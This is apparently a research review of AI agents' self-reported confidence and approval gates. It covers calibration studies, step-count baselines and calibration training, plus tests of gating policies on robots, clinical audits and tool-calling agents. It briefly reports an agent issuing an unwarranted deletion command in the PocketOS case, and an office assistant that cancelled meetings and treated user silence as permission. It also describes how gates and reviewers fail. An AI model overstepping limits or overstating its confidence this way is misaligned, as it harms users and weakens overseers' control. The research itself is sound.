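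Some models changed their behaviour a great deal with experience. Across 512 such sequences, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more contracts. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit.

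Discrimination barely improved, even in the models that earned more. A model can earn more just by accepting fewer contracts. Suppose that it can solve 50 of 100 contracts, and that it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It reports 95% confidence on 35 of the solvable contracts and 15 of the others, and 75% on the remaining 50. If it accepts everything above 50%, it takes all 100 contracts and breaks even. If its losses lead it to accept only those above 90%, it takes 50, succeeds on 35, fails on 15 and earns $20. The AUROC is 0.7 in both cases because the model's confidence in each contract is the same.

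The models that earned more had, in effect, raised their own approval threshold. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a cut-off in its stated confidence, which suggests that stated confidence affects what a model chooses to do. But average stated confidence stayed above 50% in every model, although each could complete only half of the contracts. A company can get the same benefit more dependably by raising its own approval threshold, since it has the log and doesn't need the agent to learn from past results.

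The experiment made prediction easier for the models in two ways. Their instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and almost all the contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Such extremes should be easier to tell apart than a company's ordinary work, so the lack of improvement in discrimination is a bad sign.

### Confidence during a long task

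An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its later estimates should be more accurate. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call.

Only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their solution than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks that would succeed, which improved discrimination, but then rose gradually on tasks that would fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several of these models recovered somewhat when asked to reflect on their submitted solution. GPT-4o,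 the weakest model tested, was the only one to become much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

Kaddour and colleagues found instead that agents became less confident as they worked. They asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. The size of the drop was a poor indicator of whether a task would succeed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed.

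In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent gave the estimate itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the agent read the unfinished record and give the estimate. The models, prompts and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the drift in confidence. A company that wants to use falling confidence as an alarm would first have to check that confidence falls more on failures than on successes in its own setup.

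### A baseline that only counts steps

To be worth having, estimates made late in a task should at least predict success better than the number of steps taken. Lin, Lan and colleagues compared an agent's stated confidence that it would succeed at the whole task with a simple model that uses only the step count. The model is fitted to finished tasks, using how often the agent succeeded when it was still working at step 5, step 20 and so on.

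The experiments used two kinds of task. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agent had at most six steps. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, with a limit of 50 steps. The figures below pool the estimates from every step.

| Model and task | Success rate | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, step number |
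|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

In ALFWorld, the step number is the best predictor of success by a wide margin. Successful attempts finish early and failing ones run on towards the limit, so an agent still working at step 40 is probably failing. A gate that trusted Llama more when it stated higher confidence would have done worse than chance, because its confidence averaged around 60% in the first ten steps and more than 80% in the last ten, when most of the attempts still running were going to fail.

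On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence ranked attempts slightly better than the step number but gave less accurate probabilities, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Lin, Lan and colleagues repeated this test on August 28, 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model released that February. Its attempts were so short that the step number was almost useless for ranking them (an AUROC of 0.495), and its stated confidence ranked them clearly better. Yet its calibration error was 0.248, about twice Qwen's, even though it answered more questions correctly. Whether stated confidence adds information beyond the step number therefore depends on both the model and the task.

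In all of these tests, agents were too confident in the late steps that they would complete the whole task. Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step of a HotpotQA question and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all the steps cut the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely reduced the overconfidence in late steps.

At every stage in ALFWorld, both models underestimated the chance that their next action was right, while their forecast of success on the whole task became far too high. A company that has checked the accuracy of one estimate therefore knows little about the accuracy of the other.

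ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that knows the shortest route to the goal, so the researchers could find the first action that set the agent back. In attempts with such an error, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, Qwen was 86% confident in that action and Llama was 84% confident. The agents later undid the damage about 60% of the time, but only 10% of Qwen's attempts and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because the agents had used up too many of their steps.

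Lin, Lan and colleagues also measured how calibration error changes when a trust model multiplies confidence across steps. On chains of four independent questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one case where errors were clearly linked, overconfidence in the single answers contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as the link did. These chains leave out most of the ways an agent's steps depend on each other, so the proportions could be different in real work.

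In these measurements, only small open models ran the long tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran only the short ones. The results therefore don't show that elapsed time would predict a leading agent's success on a long job better than the agent's own stated confidence. But elapsed time is easy to record, and a company should try it as a predictor before relying on stated confidence.

### Newer models and other work

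Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026. On GAIA's 165 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident, which is the safer mistake for an approval gate. On τ-bench, every model was overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved even modestly.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether the success rate rises when the least confident cases are set aside, which is the most important property for a gate. On GAIA it did for most models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 doing best. On τ-bench, most models did no better than setting cases aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. So although discrimination on τ-bench has generally improved, most models' confidence is still not useful for a gate there. These τ-bench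 results are rough, because only 26 tasks had reliable answers.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent's results vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, even with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. An agent with exactly a 70% chance of success on every task would have an AUROC of 0.5 even if it knew those odds perfectly. A low AUROC for predictions made before a task can therefore reflect unpredictable outcomes rather than poor self-knowledge. This explanation is weaker for predictions made after the task, because the agent can then review what it did.

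An agent's calibration can also improve just because it succeeds more often. An agent that always reports 75% confidence is badly overconfident if it succeeds on 27% of tasks. If its success rate rises to 75%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, even though its reports still don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. Agents have been improving quickly on these benchmarks, so the gaps between confidence and success measured on models from 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to the gaps in later models. Each new model needs new measurements, and AUROC is more informative than the calibration gap because a higher success rate doesn't automatically improve it.

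The tools an agent uses may also affect how confident it is when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% with no tools to 90% when a prompt told it to use web search and 95% after it was trained to search. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its confidence fell from 97% with no tools to 87% after it was trained to write and run Python code.

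Their explanation is that search returns much loosely relevant text that seems to support an answer, while code that crashes or prints a strange number clearly shows that something is wrong. This is plausible and suggests that a trust model should keep separate confidence records for research and programming. But the two tests also differed in subject and training method, so the tools may not be the only cause. Even 87% confidence in a wrong answer is far too high for a gate based on confidence.

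### Training agents to make better forecasts

A developer can train a model to report better confidence by adding a calibration score to its reward. The simplest version, from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from every answer. Xuan and colleagues point out that when a model reports 0% confidence, it gets a reward of 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, because the penalty for a correct answer is 1 and cancels the reward. This may make training unstable.

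Their alternative gives every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with a bonus for confidence in correct answers and a penalty for confidence in wrong ones. It favours accurate confidence reports only if the bonus and the penalty have equal weight. If the bonus has twice the weight of the penalty, an agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by reporting 67%.

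Across the models tested, rewards of this kind cut search agents' expected calibration error by up to 68% and raised their AUROC by up to 17%, enough to lift a score of 0.60 to about 0.70. Their accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained for accuracy alone. Agents trained with a local copy of Wikipedia kept the benefit when they moved to noisier live web search.

Training on harder reasoning problems has worked less well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the simpler reward to Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Calibration error fell during training, but the AUROC didn't rise. When the trained model was tested on a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. An agent granted autonomy because of its results on easy tasks could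 likewise become less accurate on hard ones without a matching drop in confidence.

They trace the problem to how the model behaves before training. It reported confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, even though many of its answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards things the model already does sometimes, so if it almost never reports 20%, training has almost no chance to reward it for doing so. The model can still improve its average by shifting between a few high numbers, which helps calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged.

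Wang and colleagues therefore first add a stage that teaches the model to use the whole scale. The model tries each practice question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the success rate is 40%, so correct answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones get 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, and copies the reasoning only from correct answers. Starting with this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five training methods they tried, across 16 benchmarks. However, the benchmarks used single questions, while an agent's task can involve dozens of actions.

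Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents on such longer tasks. At every step the agent reported its probability of eventually succeeding, and during training Hathidara scored each report against the final result. Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of earlier attempts at household chores, text-adventure games and online shopping. The AUROC of its reports rose from near chance to 0.68 on the chores, 0.72 on the games and 0.85 on the shopping. The form of the calibration reward hardly mattered. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on the shopping tasks, while a reward with no calibration part gave 0.56.

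The step number and the length of the agent's output again explained much of the result. A baseline using only these two facts scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence on the chores and the games. With the effect of both removed, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained model. Training therefore added some predictive information, but less than the headline scores suggest.

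Hathidara then trained the agent on live attempts at the household chores, six per task. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In the first three steps, when elapsed time is little help in predicting success, four versions of the reward raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Training the agent only to report its confidence in the right format raised it by 0.02, which could be chance.

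The agent attempted each task several times, so its confidence could be compared both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. From the first step, it gave lower confidence to tasks it tended to fail, but it had trouble telling good attempts from bad ones within a task.

This division is disappointing for a trust model because training has helped agents least at recognizing when the current attempt has gone wrong. Detecting such failures is the main reason to ask for an agent's confidence, since a log of past attempts can't show them. A track record sorted by task type already shows which kinds of task an agent tends to fail, although the agent's own forecast could help with a task unlike any in the log.

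### Work without an answer key

All the forecasts above were for tasks with an automatic check, such as a set of tests, a known answer or the final state of a simulated world. Much of the work companies want from agents has no such check. Kaddour and colleagues mention data analysis, experimental design and writing, where people can disagree about whether the work succeeded. The results don't show how well an agent's confidence would match a manager's verdict on a market report. Training with a calibration reward has the same limit, because it requires a verdict on every attempt.

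A company could have people judge a sample of finished work, and it might not need many judgements to improve calibration. In the HotpotQA test by Lin, Lan and colleagues, a correction fitted to 25 finished tasks gave better-calibrated estimates than the agent's raw confidence in about three-quarters of random splits of the data, and one fitted to 200 almost always did. More examples did not improve discrimination. However, those examples had clear right answers, and judgements that vary from one person to another would be noisier.

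An agent can also pass the check and still do harm. If a coding agent repaired a bug but deleted a customer's backups in the process, its 90% confidence would still count as a good forecast in these experiments. A gate meant to prevent damage needs a forecast of damage, which none of these studies collected.

Benchmark tasks also tend to come with complete instructions, which real requests often lack. An agent may report low confidence because the work is hard or because it doesn't know what the user wants, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents for two scores, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much important detail the request left out. If the second score passed a threshold, the agent asked the user a question.

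Matsnev tested this by removing details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. On household chores, the method scored 73% higher than a single confidence number on asking at the right times, a measure that penalizes both missed and needless questions. That figure is an average over five models, including GPT-5.1. The method needs no training or access to a model's internals, so it works with the closed models that many companies rent. It also sends the question to the person who can answer it. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know which shirt a customer wanted can't judge the order any better than the agent can.

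## Tests of complete approval policies

An approval policy can perform poorly even when the agent's forecasts are fairly good, because the threshold may be wrong or the reviewer may not improve decisions much. Testing a policy therefore means running the whole process, from estimate to approval to outcome. Researchers have done this with simulated robots that learn from a person's responses, with agents that audit medical records, and with agents that pass their doubtful decisions to a stronger model.

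### Robots that learn when to ask

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that picks an autonomy level together with each action. There are four levels: a person performs the action, the robot asks for approval first, the robot acts while a person watches, or the robot acts alone. When the robot asks, the feedback is the person's approval or disapproval. When a person watches, the feedback is whether they take over. The robot gets no feedback when it acts alone.

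The planner solves a stochastic shortest-path problem, which means finding the plan that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost when the results of actions can be uncertain. The cost includes the person's time. The robot needs a model of its surroundings, a list of the autonomy levels it may use for each action in each situation, and a forecast of how the person will respond, which it learns from the responses it receives.

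Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. In this invented example, the penalty is 10 for calling a person to open the door, 3 for asking for approval, and 1 for the robot opening it. If the person refuses approval, the robot must then call them to open the door. With a chance *q* of approval, asking first has an average penalty of 3 + *q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 13 − 9*q*. The robot should ask if *q* is 0.9, because the average penalty is 4.9, but it should call the person straight away if *q* is 0.2, because the average rises to 11.2. A longer route with no door might have an even lower penalty, which is why the planner chooses the route and the autonomy level together.

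A robot can't learn how a person responds at a level it never uses, so it sometimes tries a neighbouring level, more often when it estimates a low penalty for that level. If the list doesn't allow the level, the robot must first get the person's permission, which the paper calls gated exploration. Some of the list's upper limits can be permanent for legal or ethical reasons. Basich and colleagues recommend a stricter starting list where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one where testing has shown little risk.

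The paper also proves that the robot eventually uses the cheapest level in every situation, whatever forecast it starts with. This holds only under several conditions:

- Every action keeps coming up in every situation, so that the forecast converges to the person's real behaviour.
- The person responds consistently, in a pattern that doesn't change over time.
- The robot can reach the best level one step at a time, through levels that the person would at least sometimes allow.

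The proof covers only the long run and doesn't say how many responses are enough.

Basich and colleagues call the optimal level of autonomy the system's "competence", but it depends as much on the person as on the robot. If a person never lets the robot open heavy doors, its competence with heavy doors is low even if it could open them all. A person who approves too readily makes acting alone look better than it is. The robot's track record contains only the person's approvals and overrides, which it uses to predict their future responses. Its model of whether its own actions will work stays fixed.

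### Deliveries and overtaking in simulation

In the delivery simulation, a robot carried packages across a campus with road crossings and doors. It could see how much traffic there was, but its model left out visibility. Door colours meant different things in different buildings. At crossings and doors, the robot could at first only ask for approval or have a person do the job.

When the robot made the same delivery each time, it learned to use the most efficient level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter. This took 150 deliveries and about 275 responses. The table shows the share of its actions at each level.

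| Autonomy level | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person watches | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

In a simulation by Basich and colleagues, the robot asked for approval or acted under supervision only while it was learning to predict the person's responses. After that, it either acted alone or handed over completely. They attribute this to the costs in their simulation and don't expect it in every setting.

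Across the whole campus, the robot used the most efficient level in only about 90% of situations, because it had stopped visiting most of them. An efficient robot avoids the experience that the proof requires. When each delivery was chosen at random, the figure rose to nearly 100%, but this took about 450 deliveries and 375 responses.

In the driving simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. Before pulling out, it had to get approval or hand over control. Once in the oncoming lane, it couldn't safely stop and wait, so a person had to watch or drive. An approval gate belongs before the point where waiting becomes dangerous. For example, a coding agent should get approval before it starts a database migration that it can't safely pause.

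The car reached the lowest-cost level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses, and ended up passing the obstacle without supervision. That is impressively fast but also worrying, because even 60 favourable responses about the same manoeuvre would support a reliability of only about 95%, which is far too low for driving into oncoming traffic. Basich and colleagues mainly measured the car's choice of level and its expected costs, not crashes. They also simulated the person, and left tests with real people to future work.

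### Inconsistent answers and missing information

Suppose a person approves half of a robot's requests to open closed doors and refuses the other half. The person may be answering at random, or may be responding to something the robot's model leaves out. If they always approve light doors and always refuse heavy ones, adding door weight to the model makes their answers predictable.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues automated this step in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020). The system looks for an action it has tried at least 30 times in some situation without being able to predict the response confidently. It checks which unused information from its sensors correlates best with the responses. It adds that information to its forecast, retrains the forecast on 75% of the data and tests it on the other 25%. The system keeps the new information if the forecast improves by a set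 amount and no other situation becomes unpredictable.

At first, the simulated robot considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, door size and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling, and gave a random response 5% of the time. Basich and colleagues made the test harder by adding misleading clues. In one building, for example, a door's colour always matched its size.

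With random deliveries, the improved robot found the right information and reached the most efficient autonomy level in nearly 100% of situations, while the standard robot improved by only a few percentage points. With the same delivery each time, the standard robot reached that level in less than 40% of the situations it had visited. It trailed the improved robot by more than 40 percentage points, even though it had received over 100 more responses. But the improved robot never discovered that visibility mattered, because the route had only one crossing and visibility there never changed.

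This approach could help with the earlier problem of how finely to sort a track record. A company could start with broad categories and split a category only when reviewers' decisions within it look inconsistent. If reviewers approve half of a coding agent's deletions, for instance, the company might find from the log that they approve the ones with a recent backup. However, the method can only find distinctions in information that the system already collects, and it would learn a reviewer's prejudices too. Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform.

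A related method tries to detect unfamiliar surroundings before a robot acts in them. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) had a robot compare its camera image with places it had already seen. The robot asked a person about its competence only when none of those places looked similar. Their demonstration used recorded images from one building, where the robot could spot people in corridors but not in a cluttered laboratory.

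### Choosing a threshold and testing it on new cases

Language-model agents have had a stricter test, though of a simpler policy. Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI published their READY framework in September 2026 with a trial on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes or no, or said that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and stated its confidence as a percentage. An answer counted as a success if it matched the reference answer. Sixteen systems did all 750 audits.

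The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On one half, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest audits to a human reviewer while keeping the combined reliability of agent and reviewer at least five percentage points above the target. They then applied the same threshold to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its combined reliability in that second half reached the target.

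The split matters because the best threshold on any set of cases performs well partly by luck, and the five-point margin allows for this. Across 31 targets of up to 85%, the margin raised the share of chosen policies that qualified on the new cases from 46% to 95%.

For a target of 76%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 kept 264 of the 375 new audits and sent 111 to review. It was right on 221 of the 264 (83.7%, with a lower bound of about 79.5%). Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, so the lower bound for the combined system is 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%. Sonnet 5 qualified because this is well above the target.

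The table gives results for six of the systems. Accuracy and AUROC come from the half used to choose thresholds, and the other figures come from the new cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Combined reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
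| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GLM-5.2's combined reliability was just above 76%, but with 375 cases that could easily be luck. It didn't qualify because policies were judged on the lower bound of their reliability. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't have made its policy qualify, because the reviewer would have seen only about one case in nine.

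### What discrimination is worth

Chatrath and colleagues emphasise the comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The two were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review, which they attribute to Sonnet 5's better discrimination. The gap depends heavily on the target. At a target of 71%, the chosen thresholds sent 12.0% of Sonnet 5's audits to review and 12.5% of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 didn't qualify. At 80%, the figures were 41.6% and 59.2%.

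The two systems also differed more than they seemed to. The published verdict counts imply that Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% of the new cases and GPT-5.4 on only 69.3%. The researchers had already chosen the thresholds, so this gap doesn't explain why the thresholds differ, but it shows how much accuracy can change between two samples of 375 cases.

An agent with better discrimination can still need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems, yet it needed far more review than MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate. An agent that uses only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds, and Qwen's nearest usable one was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence levels and met the selection target only when everything was reviewed. A company could check for this problem before buying an agent by counting how many different confidence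 percentages it reports.

Even so, stated confidence helped in choosing which audits to review. If a company had reviewed a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's audits, again with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, combined reliability would have been about 79.6%. Choosing them by stated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.68, raised it to 85.6%.

Chatrath and colleagues tested a cruder rule that did about as well as confidence alone. It sent every "missing data" and "ambiguous" verdict to review, whatever the agent's confidence, and applied a confidence threshold only to yes and no. On average it sent 48.9% of audits to review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although it didn't do better for every system. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time, but the uncertain verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for yes and no. Confidence still helped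 to rank cases within each type of verdict, so a company should probably use both verdict type and confidence.

### Handing doubtful decisions to a stronger model

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested a gate meant mainly to save money. Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI, chooses from a fixed list of options, such as which tool to call, and gives its confidence, but it can't write text. If its confidence reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the choice. Otherwise a stronger, more expensive language model, Qwen3.8-Max, makes the decision from scratch. It isn't quite a reviewer, because it doesn't approve or reject Jev's choice.

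The main test used 100 simulated tasks. A task succeeded if the system ended in the right state and the agent broke no rules. Qwen3.8-Max working alone succeeded on 88 tasks and needed 4.10 calls per task. The table shows the results with Jev at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Coverage (share of decisions Jev made) | Invalid share of those decisions | Tasks completed | Strong-model calls per task |
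|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.40% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 0.45% | 91% | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 51.4% | 0.49% | 91% | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 46.8% | 0% | 88% | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | 43.9% | 0% | 88% | 2.30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, 250 of Jev's 251 decisions were valid, and the one invalid decision was harmless. If the decisions were independent, this result would support a reliability of about 98% at 95% confidence. Many of them came from the same tasks, so the actual support is weaker.

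Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut coverage from 0.69 to 0.44 and gained almost nothing, since there was only one invalid decision to prevent. Success fell to the level the stronger model reached alone. The size of that fall is uncertain, because when Wu and Lim ran Qwen3.8-Max alone a second time, 15 of the 100 tasks had a different result and its total rose from 88 to 91. Sending more cases for review helps only if the reviewer handles those cases better than the agent does.

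Jev was only moderately well calibrated (Brier score 0.103, ECE 0.129), but this did little harm because its confidence ranked decisions well. The area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.019, compared with 0.145 for choosing at random which decisions to hand over. Many of its valid decisions had confidence between 0.5 and 0.95, so it was probably too cautious in that range, and a company that read 0.7 as a 30% chance of error would have paid for needless checks.

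### Choosing an action and deciding whether to act

The strong results came mostly from easy decisions. Wu and Lim also tested Jev on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of requests that programs can answer by calling functions. Jev picked the right function 98.4% of the time. In 100 separate cases where it had to decide whether to call any function, it was right only 52% of the time. Its average confidence in wrong calls was 0.778, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let many of them through.

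Another experiment covered 1,440 decisions of six kinds. Jev made no mistakes in choosing tools, gathering information or following a workflow, but it got 117 of 240 decisions about risk wrong, and 75 of 240 about whether to ask for clarification. The PocketOS deletion was this kind of failure, because Cursor formed a valid deletion command but shouldn't have sent it. A track record that pooled all these kinds of decision would hide this weakness.

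The options on the list also affected how much harm a mistake could do. In 240 decisions, Wu and Lim included one tempting wrong option, which was either an irreversible change or a harmless request for information. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 83.3% and 84.2%. But Jev wrongly made an irreversible change in 10.0% of decisions when the tempting option was irreversible, and in 1.7% when it was harmless. This is good evidence for taking dangerous options off the list when a task doesn't need them, instead of relying on confidence to catch their misuse.

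Wu and Lim later tested the same 0.5 threshold on 60 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, which was a fairer trial than the tasks used to produce the table. The gated agent succeeded on 85% of tasks at 5.7 cents per task, while the strong model alone succeeded on 90% at 21.1 cents. A cheap language model that decided for itself when to call the strong one succeeded on 92% at 4.1 cents. With only 60 tasks, none of the differences in success was statistically significant, but the results give no reason to prefer a separate confidence gate on these tasks. The audit found no wrong choices of tool in any version, so there was nothing for Jev to improve.

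### Learning, success and the missing reviewers

The robots in the simulations kept learning, while the thresholds for the language-model agents stayed fixed. It is difficult to combine learning with a statistical guarantee. Under READY's rules, anyone who changes a threshold after seeing the test results must qualify it again on fresh cases, and a new model version needs a new test. A company that adjusted its gate every month and tested each version this way would need 375 new cases a month, each with a known answer. It could reasonably tighten the gate as soon as failures appear and save the fresh cases for decisions to loosen it.

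None of these experiments tests a policy that combines the agent's confidence in each action with a growing record of outcomes for each type of task. The robots use past responses but no stated confidence. The language-model agents use confidence, but past outcomes are used only to choose or evaluate a fixed threshold. The rule that sent uncertain verdicts to review comes closest because it combines confidence with a category known to be unreliable.

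The experiments also define success differently. The robots succeed by choosing the level that suits the person, even if that person allows dangerous actions. The audit agents succeed by matching the reference verdict, which they can do despite serious procedural errors. When Chatrath and colleagues also required agents to avoid such errors, accuracy fell by 4.5 to 13.1 points. The average share of audits sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and two Gemini systems that had needed about 38% review at the 76% target now needed 100%. For these two systems, the definition of success made more difference than any plausible improvement in their confidence scores.

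The reviewer is the least realistic part of the experiments. A simulated person who answers at random 5% of the time doesn't get tired, rush or come to trust the robot too much. The audits had no reviewers, and the calculation assumes that a clinician would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the audits that its policy sent to review, so a clinician would have to raise this to 90% on cases chosen because they looked doubtful.

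Many of the results depend on that assumption. The average share of audits sent to review rises from 53.0% to 76.3% if reviewers are right 80% of the time, and falls to 38.9% if they are always right. The assumption also limits how accurate any policy can be. No agent was right more than 90% of the time on the cases it kept, so no combined system could exceed 90%. For a target of 85%, the five-point margin required 90% accuracy on the first set of cases, which meant reviewing nearly everything. The 76% target was only slightly above the best agents' accuracy without review, and far below the 97.5% threshold in the earlier example of a $5 review and a $200 failure.

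Wu and Lim's test is the only one that included a real handler for the doubtful cases. They repeated it with three strong models, and the agent failed 21 tasks in all. Jev made no wrong decisions in those tasks, and every failure came from how the strong model handled the task after taking over.

Chatrath and colleagues report the success rate reviewers would need for each policy to qualify. Sonnet 5's policy needs 67.7% at the 76% target, GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's needs 89.0%. Clinicians could check the paper's assumption about reviewers by reviewing the 111 audits that Sonnet 5's policy held back. If they got 100 right, the lower bound on their success rate would be about 84%. That is well above what Sonnet 5's policy needs but too low for GPT-5.6-Luna's, which qualifies only if reviewers are very nearly as good as the paper assumed.

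## How well people and automated checks review agents' actions

A trust model depends on reviewers to stop the bad actions that its gate holds for review. Their approvals and refusals may also serve as evidence for what the agent can later do alone. In that case, a careless approval lets a mistake through and also counts in the agent's favour.

### Office assistants that learned from their users

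Friday, the meeting assistant mentioned earlier, was part of a system called Electric Elves. Its first version learned from its user's decisions how much autonomy to take. For each decision, Friday asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It stored the answers with about a dozen facts about the situation and used them to build two decision trees, which sort new cases by a series of simple tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether to ask the user first.

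Early tests were promising. But when Friday asked its user for a decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even if colleagues were already sitting in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. Once the system ran around the clock, it made some serious mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and it volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

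The users' answers may have been sensible, but a user who lets an agent handle a routine delay hasn't agreed to let it cancel on a director, and the trees had no information about how much worse that mistake would be. The system also treated a user's silence as permission once the time limit passed. An approval gate has the same flaw if it lets an action through whenever the reviewer is slow to respond.

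Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, which plans a sequence of actions by weighing the probability and harm or benefit of each outcome. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting grew with time, and the new system did not allow a fourth delay. For a small meeting with the user still in the office, their model gives an expected utility of 14.8 if Friday immediately decides alone, −277 if it asks the user and waits indefinitely, and about 42 if it asks but decides alone when no answer comes. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

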